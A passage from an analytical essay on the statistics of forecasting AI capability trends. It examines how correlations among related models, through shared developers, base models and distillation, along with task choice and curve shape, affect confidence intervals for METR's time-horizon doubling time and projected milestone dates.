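The value of 0.45 is the correlation between text prediction errors of models from the same paper. It is a reasonable starting point for frontier models that share a base, but nobody has shown that their errors around a capability trend are equally correlated. The method also sets every correlation between papers to zero, even if the papers came from the same company or used the same architecture.

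### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Later work has changed the estimates far more than accounting for the within-paper correlation did. A halving time of 8.4 months means efficiency improves about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* rounds this to 3-fold and uses updated data to give a new 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Its guess for the current rate is around 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This guess includes training after pretraining, which the 2024 study left out.

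The 2024 equation treats all developers' methods as equally good at any given date, but Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and computing power to use partly based on how good their methods are. The errors are then correlated with an explanatory variable, which biases the estimate itself. Modelling the correlations between errors does not remove this bias. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, Whitfill's first-pass calculation suggests that the rate could be overstated by a factor of nine.

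The benefit of a new method can also depend on the scale of training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from small models one at a time and found that most made little difference. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023 at the largest scales, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study extrapolated. The switch to the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more at larger scales. Rising spending on computing power can therefore be mistaken for steady progress in methods. However, their experiments were small, and they extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude.

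Other estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, for fixed data and model size, and the highest from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The MIRI estimate uses a record rule, which keeps only models that reached a given capability with less computing power than any before them, and then takes a subjectively weighted average of the resulting trends. Epoch AI lists the median of these trends as 16-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3-fold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues' work on the capability index found about 6-fold after dropping distilled models, with a range from 1-fold to 50-fold.

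These studies don't all measure the same thing, but their results differ much more than the two intervals in the 2024 study do. Modelling the correlations correctly makes an interval more reliable only if the equation for the trend is also roughly right.

### Random effects for developers and base models

The block-diagonal matrix has one kind of cluster, but frontier models fall into clusters by both developer and base model. A random-effects model gives each level its own share of the error:

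y = a + bx + d + g + e

Here y is the logarithm of a model's horizon and x is its release date. Models from the same developer share d, models built on the same base share g, and each model has its own e. The terms d, g and e are random draws from distributions with a mean of zero.

Suppose the variances of d, g and e are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1. Two models on the same base share both d and g, so their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Two models from the same developer on different bases share only d, so their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Errors of models from different developers are uncorrelated.

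Random effects have an advantage over a fixed level for each developer because the estimated variances also apply to developers and base models that don't exist yet. A forecast for a model built on a future base can therefore include the chance that the base will be unusually good or bad.

The variances are hard to estimate from a few groups. Among the eight models, both developers' residuals average about zero, so the best estimate of the developer variance is zero. The fit then reduces to the ordinary line, with the same interval as before. Two developers are too few to rule out developer effects, so the analyst would have to take a plausible variance from another source.

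Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 models on a general knowledge and reasoning test to their training compute, release period and developer. Differences between developers explained 14% to 18% of the variation in scores, and 47% remained unexplained. Developers therefore account for about a quarter of the variation not due to compute or release period, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.25 between models from the same developer.

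This figure can't be applied directly to frontier models, because the dataset consists mostly of open models and excludes reasoning models. Models from the same developer also varied a lot in how efficiently they used computing power. Among the ten main developers, after adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Developer and base model need separate terms. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 models on a public leaderboard to 211 base models, an average of 3.6 models per base. They clustered their standard errors by developer, which treats two companies' models as independent even if both companies fine-tuned the same base. A term for the base would link those models.

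### A tree of related models

Biologists met the same problem decades earlier. They often tested whether two traits evolve together by treating each species as a separate observation. Felsenstein (1985) pointed out in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* that species on a branching family tree are not independent, so methods that assume independence overstate the significance of their results.

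His solution assumes that a trait follows a random walk along each branch of the tree. Two species share every change that happened before their lineages split, and their later changes are independent. The covariance between their trait values is therefore the length of the path they share from the root, where length is measured as the variance that builds up along the path.

A random-effects model with effects for developer and base model is a simple tree of this kind. A full family tree can have more levels, for instance if a company continues training an old base model to make a new one.

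Four of the eight models are enough to show the method. Assume that GPT-4 0314 and GPT-4 1106 share a base, that o3 has a different base from the same developer, and that Claude Opus 4.5 is unrelated. The branch for each developer has length 0.3, the branch for each base 0.3 and the branch for each model 0.4, as in the example above. These lengths and the shared base are assumptions for illustration. The covariances are:

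| | GPT-4 0314 | GPT-4 1106 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| o3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries add up to 6.4, so the variance of a simple average is 6.4/16, or 0.4. For estimating the average level, the four models are therefore equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. The best weighting raises this to 2.7 by giving Claude Opus 4.5 37% of the weight, o3 26% and each GPT-4 18%. For estimating the slope of an ordinary fitted line, the four count as 3.8 independent models, because the related models are spread over two years.

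Felsenstein's method replaces the models with independent contrasts, which are differences between relatives. Each contrast, as LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* explains, summarizes the change across one branching point of the tree. Four models give three contrasts:

1. Subtract GPT-4 0314 from GPT-4 1106. The errors they share through their base and developer cancel, leaving only their own branches, with a total variance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.
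2. Average the two GPT-4s and subtract the result from o3. The developer's error now cancels. The average contributes a variance of 0.5 and o3 contributes 0.7, for a total of 1.2.
3. Combine the three OpenAI models, giving the GPT-4 average 7/12 of the weight and o3 5/12, and subtract the result from Claude Opus 4.5. Nothing cancels, and the variance is 1.59.

| Contrast | Years apart | Doublings apart | Variance | Doublings a year |
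|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two GPT-4s | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| o3 and the GPT-4s | 1.77 | 5.09 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and the OpenAI models | 1.64 | 4.37 | 1.59 | 2.67 |

If Δx and Δy are the differences in date and log horizon, and v is the variance, the slope is

b = Σ(ΔxΔy/v) / Σ(Δx²/v)

The result is 2.50 doublings a year, a doubling time of 146 days. An ordinary line through the same four models gives 138 days. The tree lowers the growth rate because it gives more weight to the comparison between the two GPT-4s, whose horizons were almost the same. If they share a base model, much of their error cancels in the difference between them, so their similar horizons are stronger evidence of slow growth than they would be for unrelated models.

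The standard error rises from 0.40 to 0.61. With three contrasts and one slope to estimate, only two degrees of freedom remain, and the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 5.1 doublings a year. A useful estimate would need many more models.

### Unknown parents

The estimated doubling time also depends on the assumed lineage tree. It falls back to 138 days if the two GPT-4s share a developer but not a base model. Developers of closed models seldom publish enough about the models' ancestry to settle such questions, and branch lengths would be uncertain even if they did.

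Records for open models are better but unreliable. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. But according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face makes reporting a model's parent optional and has no way to check the reports.

Researchers developed a method for inferring a tree of model lineage from the probabilities that models assign to texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and its descendants inherit some of that increase. On 25 small trees that the researchers built, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time on most of these trees.

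The method needs a list of all the training tasks and assumes that no model in the tree is missing. It also needs the probabilities the models assign to any text the investigator supplies, so an interface that returns only a model's answers isn't enough. Frontier models are unlikely to meet these conditions because they are built from unreleased checkpoints and private data.

*PhyloLM* (2024) builds a tree using only the similarity of models' outputs. Ogawa and colleagues note that this tree has no root and doesn't show which model came first. This would not matter for estimating a slope, because the variance of a contrast depends only on the lengths of the paths between models. The harder problem is that similar outputs don't imply similar errors around a capability trend, so distances between outputs can't serve directly as branch lengths.

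Distillation breaks the tree structure because a student model inherits from both its base and its teacher. In a tree, the two smallest correlations among any three models must be equal. Suppose a student has a correlation of 0.5 with another model built on the same base and 0.4 with its teacher, and the teacher and the other model are uncorrelated. The two smallest correlations are then 0 and 0.4, so no tree fits. Merged models, which combine the parameters of several others, cause the same problem.

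Generalised least squares can still handle such cases, because it requires a valid covariance matrix but not a tree. If the student's error is 0.5 times one parent's error plus 0.4 times the other's plus a new independent term, the covariances follow directly. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) used a network of this kind to predict the test results of open models. It linked each of up to 2,934 models to all its known parents and favoured estimates in which linked models had similar skills. This raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

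For frontier models, the weights are unknown and sometimes the parents are too. Both studies by Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, which works only if the developer discloses the distillation. For example, Epoch AI sees some chance that o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. If so, o3 has a parent that is missing from the eight-model dataset, and any other model distilled from GPT-4.5 would share some of o3's error.

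## What published intervals on AI milestones include

A confidence interval reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Few published intervals for AI progress account for dependence among models, and some omit variation between models, so no single correction factor can correct them all.

### METR's headline interval

Kwa and colleagues give their doubling time of 207 days a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the data at three levels. Each of its 10,000 rounds has four steps:

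1. Draw families of similar tasks at random with replacement.
2. Draw tasks with replacement within each chosen family.
3. Draw the models' runs with replacement within each chosen task.
4. Refit every model's success curve, then the line through the horizons.

Every resampling round behind METR's interval for the doubling time keeps the same 12 frontier models and release dates. The interval therefore shows how much the doubling time might change if METR had tested those models on other tasks of the same kind. With unlimited tasks and runs, it would shrink to a single value, even if the models were scattered widely around the trend line.

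A rough projection from OpenAI's o1 shows how this interval affects the date of a milestone. In December 2024, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours. Horizons would reach 167 hours by July 2028 if they doubled every 166 days, by June 2029 if they doubled every 207 days, and by March 2030 if they doubled every 240 days.

### A separate row for the models

A sensitivity figure in the same paper does allow for variation between models. Each row shows the dates for a 167-hour horizon that result from 10,000 random changes of one kind. Separate rows redraw the tasks, the runs and the models, while others vary the statistical settings or add noise to the human completion times. A box marks the middle half of the dates, and whiskers extend from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

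The row for models shows how much the date depends on which models happen to be in the data. The paper redraws models individually, as if they were independent, so this row doesn't account for shared base models or training methods. The paper shows the row's range only in a chart. Its discussion gives an 80% range of mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. The introduction puts the late end at mid-2031, but the paper also describes the 80% range as about two years wide, which fits mid-2030 better.

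Other results in the paper are enough to estimate how much uncertainty the models contribute. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96, meaning that the line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the log horizons. For a line through n points,

b / SE(b) = √[R²(n − 2) / (1 − R²)]

With 12 models and an R² of 0.96, the slope is 15.5 times its standard error. Its 95% interval extends 14% either side of the estimate, which gives a doubling time of 181 to 242 days. So even if the models were independent, they would contribute nearly as much uncertainty as the tasks. If dependence doubled the slope's variance, the range would be 172 to 260 days. A higher R² would narrow both ranges.

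### A Bayesian reanalysis

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates task difficulties, model abilities and the trend together. Each task's difficulty depends on its human completion time plus a random deviation. Each AI model's ability is the trend's value on its release date plus a random deviation. The forecast therefore includes both uncertainty about the tasks and scatter among the models. But the models' deviations are treated as independent, so GPT-5 being above the trend doesn't make GPT-5.2 more likely to be above it.

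With a straight-line trend, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (about 131 days), with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months (113 to 155 days). A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the model and the prior assumptions are right. METR's bootstrap for models since 2023 gives the same central estimate but a wider interval, 107 to 161 days, even though it ignores scatter among models. The interval may be wider because METR redraws whole families of similar tasks, whereas Moss gives each task its own deviation.

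Moss also fitted three curved trends. One of them, which levels off, almost never reaches a one-month horizon. The others give these dates:

| Trend | One month: mean | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: mean | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
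| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

All four trends fit the existing data about equally well. For the one-month horizon, the mean dates in the table are up to ten months apart, less than the width of any one interval. For the 125-year horizon, they are up to 31 months apart, more than the 28-month width of the straight line's interval. The choice of curve therefore matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

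The straight line gives a date of September 2028, eleven months later than the eight-model line, although both have the same doubling time. The definition of a month may explain most of the gap. Counting a calendar month of 720 hours instead of 167 working hours would add 2.1 doublings, or about nine months.

Moss calls all these intervals too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exactly known. The public data contain only the average time for each task, typically from two or three successful attempts.

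Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that many of the longest tasks have only an estimated time, which adds more noise. METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that the curved trends would probably fit the data from before 2023 poorly. Moss then added the older models and reported much the same result, except for a visible kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly.

The analysis assumes that models deviate from the trend independently, which is another reason to consider these intervals too narrow, though Moss doesn't list it. If a new training method improved most of the 2025 models, the analysis would tend to count that shared improvement as several separate pieces of evidence for a steep trend.

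### How far shared task errors cancel

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's time horizon, because task errors common to all the models cancel out in the slope.

The conclusion is sound, but much of its support comes from the length of the record. The horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes, so an error of one doubling at either end changes the estimated growth rate only modestly. METR observes in later notes that it hardly matters to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

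METR's published intervals also allow a rough test of how much the errors cancel. For the eight models used throughout, the intervals on individual horizons correspond to standard deviations of 0.37 to 0.57 doublings. Independent errors of that size would give the slope a standard error of 0.21 doublings a year, and errors mostly common to all the models would give a smaller one. But METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 corresponds to a larger standard error, 0.29 doublings a year.

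The slope's variance is therefore about 1.9 times what independent task errors would produce, even though cancellation should have made it smaller. The comparison is approximate because METR's trend uses a somewhat different set of models, but that set is larger, which should make METR's slope more precise.

The likely explanation is that models share task errors mainly with models of similar ability. A model's estimated horizon depends most on tasks of about that length, so GPT-4's depends heavily on tasks lasting a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks lasting hours. If METR happened to choose long tasks that were easy for their length, the estimates for recent models would all rise while GPT-4's barely changed, which would make the trend line steeper.

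Errors in the human times can have the same effect, and their direction is uncertain. People failed more than half the time on many of the longest tasks, and METR uses only successful attempts, which according to Kwa and colleagues probably makes these tasks look shorter than they are. A later METR note points out that the longest estimates in noisy data tend to be too high, which would make the same tasks look longer than they are. The measured growth is too slow if the first effect is stronger and too fast if the second is.

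ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals on individual horizons by 14%, and that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Neither result changes the slope much. However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a pattern that could change the doubling time.

### The change of tasks in January 2026

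METR's switch to its current task suite provides a more direct test. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. If task errors were common to all models, the horizons would have moved by about the same factor. Instead they moved like this:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change (doublings) |
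|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5 | −0.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

The eight models' horizons changed by an average of −0.16 doublings. The three older models fell by 0.9 on average and the five newer ones rose by 0.3, so the changes mainly made the trend line steeper. The fitted doubling time is 166 days with the old horizons and 131 days with the new ones. METR reports almost the same change for its own selection of models since 2023, from 165 days to 131.

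The argument that shared errors cancel is stronger for comparisons within the older or newer group of models. Every older model's estimate fell and every newer model's rose, so comparisons between neighbouring models changed less than comparisons across the whole period. GPT-5 is the main exception, because its estimate rose by half a doubling relative to Claude Opus 4.5's.

The flat stretch in task difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may help explain why the older models' horizons changed so much. All three horizons fall in that range, where a small change in the pass rate corresponds to a large change in the horizon. METR also switched to new testing software at the same time, which on the old tasks alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Across all the models, though, METR attributes only a small share of the changes to software.

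The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weaker support for the interval than it seems, because the interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 170 old tasks stayed in the suite, some of them revised. With this much overlap, chance alone would usually cause a smaller shift.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. A bootstrap can't account for that possibility because it only resamples tasks already in the suite.

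The doubling time since 2019 remained at 196 days, partly because METR had no new measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old horizons. A long record also reduces the effect of errors at either end, but forecasters who rely on the faster recent trend lose much of that benefit.

### From a growth rate to a date

If the errors are independent, the eight-model line reaches 167 hours between January 2027 and January 2029. The next table shows how this range changes when dependence multiplies the slope's variance. The table treats only the slope as uncertain and holds the centre of the line fixed. Including uncertainty in the line's height would move each end of the range for independent errors by about two weeks.

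| Variance inflation | Doubling time (days) | Earliest date | Latest date | Width (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100–190 | January 2027 | January 2029 | 24 |
| 2 | 90–230 | November 2026 | January 2030 | 38 |
| 3 | 85–280 | September 2026 | January 2031 | 52 |
| 5 | 75–425 | July 2026 | March 2034 | 92 |

The central date is October 2027 in every row. Doubling the variance moves the early end forward by about two months and the late end back by about eleven. The date interval is lopsided because the date depends on 1/b, where b is the slope, and dependence makes it more so. If δ is the margin of error on the slope, the late side is longer than the early side by a factor of

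(b + δ) / (b − δ)

The factor is 1.9 with independent errors and 2.6 with the variance doubled. As δ approaches b, the slowest plausible growth rate approaches zero and the latest date moves later without limit. For the eight models, δ reaches b when the variance is about 10.5 times its value under independent errors. The random walk, in which shocks accumulate, also gave no latest date at the 95% level.

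Dependence therefore mainly weakens the case for ruling out late dates, and does little to support early forecasts. Someone who expects a one-month horizon sooner than the line implies needs a reason to expect faster growth, such as a curved trend.

### Why METR's interval can't simply be widened

The same inflation doesn't apply to METR's interval of 107 to 161 days. METR's bootstrap measures how the trend changes with different tasks and holds the models fixed, so the interval doesn't include the models' scatter around the trend line. A factor for dependence among models describes how much that scatter understates the error in the slope. Doubling the interval's variance would give about 102 to 184 days, but that range has no clear meaning.

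Multiplying would also count some dependence twice. Each round of the bootstrap gives all the models the same new set of tasks, so the slope's standard error of 0.29 doublings a year already includes the tendency of recent models' estimates to rise and fall together when the tasks change.

A better method keeps the two sources separate:

Var(b) = task variance + inflation × model variance

The tasks contribute 0.29² to the variance, and the eight models contribute 0.35². With an inflation of 2 applied to the model variance, the combined standard error is 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the models alone. With the same multiplier of 2.45 as before, the 95% range for the milestone date is about October 2026 to September 2030.

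This sum slightly overstates the uncertainty, because random measurement error in individual models adds to their scatter and is therefore counted in both terms. But most of the error from the choice of tasks tilts the fitted trend, which doesn't show up in the residuals. Adding the two variances is therefore more accurate than leaving either one out.

Moss's interval already includes scatter among the models, so it makes sense to adjust it for dependence. But multiplying the whole variance would also inflate the part that comes from the tasks. It would be better to refit the analysis with correlated deviations for models from the same base or period.

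### Task choice and curve shape

Many of these forecasters consider other problems more serious than the number of models. Kwa and colleagues write that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and doubts about how well the tasks represent real work, neither of which their sensitivity figure includes. The METR note on modelling choices ranks task selection as the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

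The eight-model forecast gives a common scale for comparing some of these effects:

| Change | Central date for 167 hours | Difference from October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 horizons lowered by 35% | January 2028 | 3 months later |
| Old task suite | June 2028 | 8 months later |
| Task lengths based on expert maintainers' times | July 2028 to March 2029 | 10 to 18 months later |
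| Quadratic trend | August 2026 | 14 months earlier |
| Variance doubled | October 2027 | None, but the latest date is 11 months later |

The first row reflects the choice of success curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The third row depends on whose working time defines a task's length. When METR timed people on a few issues from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. A month of a maintainer's work is a much harder target than a month of a contractor's, but the sample is too small to establish a general ratio.

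Milestone dates also depend on the required reliability. In Moss's straight-line analysis, raising the required success rate on a randomly chosen month-long task from 50% to 80% delays the one-month milestone from September 2028 to October 2030. Kwa and Barry questioned how Moss calculated the 80% horizons. For one of the newest models, Moss's figure was about 5 minutes and METR's was 42. Even if the delay is smaller, an interval around the 50% trend can't cover it, because requiring a higher success rate changes the question being forecast.

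Different tasks can also produce very different growth rates. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. They suspect that the second figure is too short because people underestimated how long the easiest problems take. Randomly resampling tasks from either set would be unlikely to reproduce the other set's result.

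The choice of trend matters even more for distant milestones. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024 and 2025, much of the probability for a one-month horizon moved to 2027, about two years before their main estimate. They had little confidence in this version because it used only seven models. METR's notes give a more extreme example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model predicts when AI will be able to take over all of a developer's coding work. Changing only the parameter that controls how quickly doubling times shorten can move that date from 2028 to 2050.

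Task choice and curve shape therefore probably matter more than dependence for the central date, and they matter much more for the far future. But dependence also makes it harder to identify the right curve, because having fewer effectively independent models leaves more curves plausible. If dependence doubled the variance of the upward bend across the eight models, the bend would be 1.8 standard errors from zero instead of 2.6, and no longer significant.

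### Forecasts and measurements in 2026

The choice of trend can matter even for a forecast within a single year. Early in 2026, Cotra predicted a frontier horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because growth might have sped up.

If the working week that Faisal reports for recent models corresponds to a 40-hour horizon, the outcome by November was at the top of Cotra's range. Reaching 40 hours from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours requires 2.9 doublings in a year. That is close to the eight-model line's 2.79 and well above the rate of just under two a year that Cotra started from. Using the faster recent trend would have improved her forecast more than adjusting for dependence, which widens the range without raising its centre.

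A capability index of Anthropic's models suggests a sharper change, according to METR's estimate reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If the eight-model line had accelerated as much, it would have reached a 167-hour horizon by about November 2026, which did not happen. The two results are compatible because index points and doublings are different units, and GPT-6 Astra, the model Faisal names, comes from OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

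The index estimate also comes from a single developer, so a company-wide change would affect all its models together. dprkay noticed that at least two pairs of points on METR's graph of Anthropic's scores may be near-duplicates.

Outside forecasters can't easily tell whether the faster growth reflects a lasting change, such as AI speeding up research, or a one-off gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A lasting change and a one-off gain imply different slopes for any forecast, and an interval fitted to past scores doesn't include that uncertainty.

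As the frontier has moved closer to the 167-hour milestone, errors in the estimated current horizon have come to affect the projected date more than errors in the growth rate. A 40-hour horizon in November 2026 leaves 2.1 doublings, which take about seven months at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, so the threshold would be reached around July 2027. If growth were 20% slower, that date would be about two months later. If the true horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, it would be nearly four months later. The argument that shared errors cancel does not apply to an error in the current horizon. The title of METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes the warning that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".
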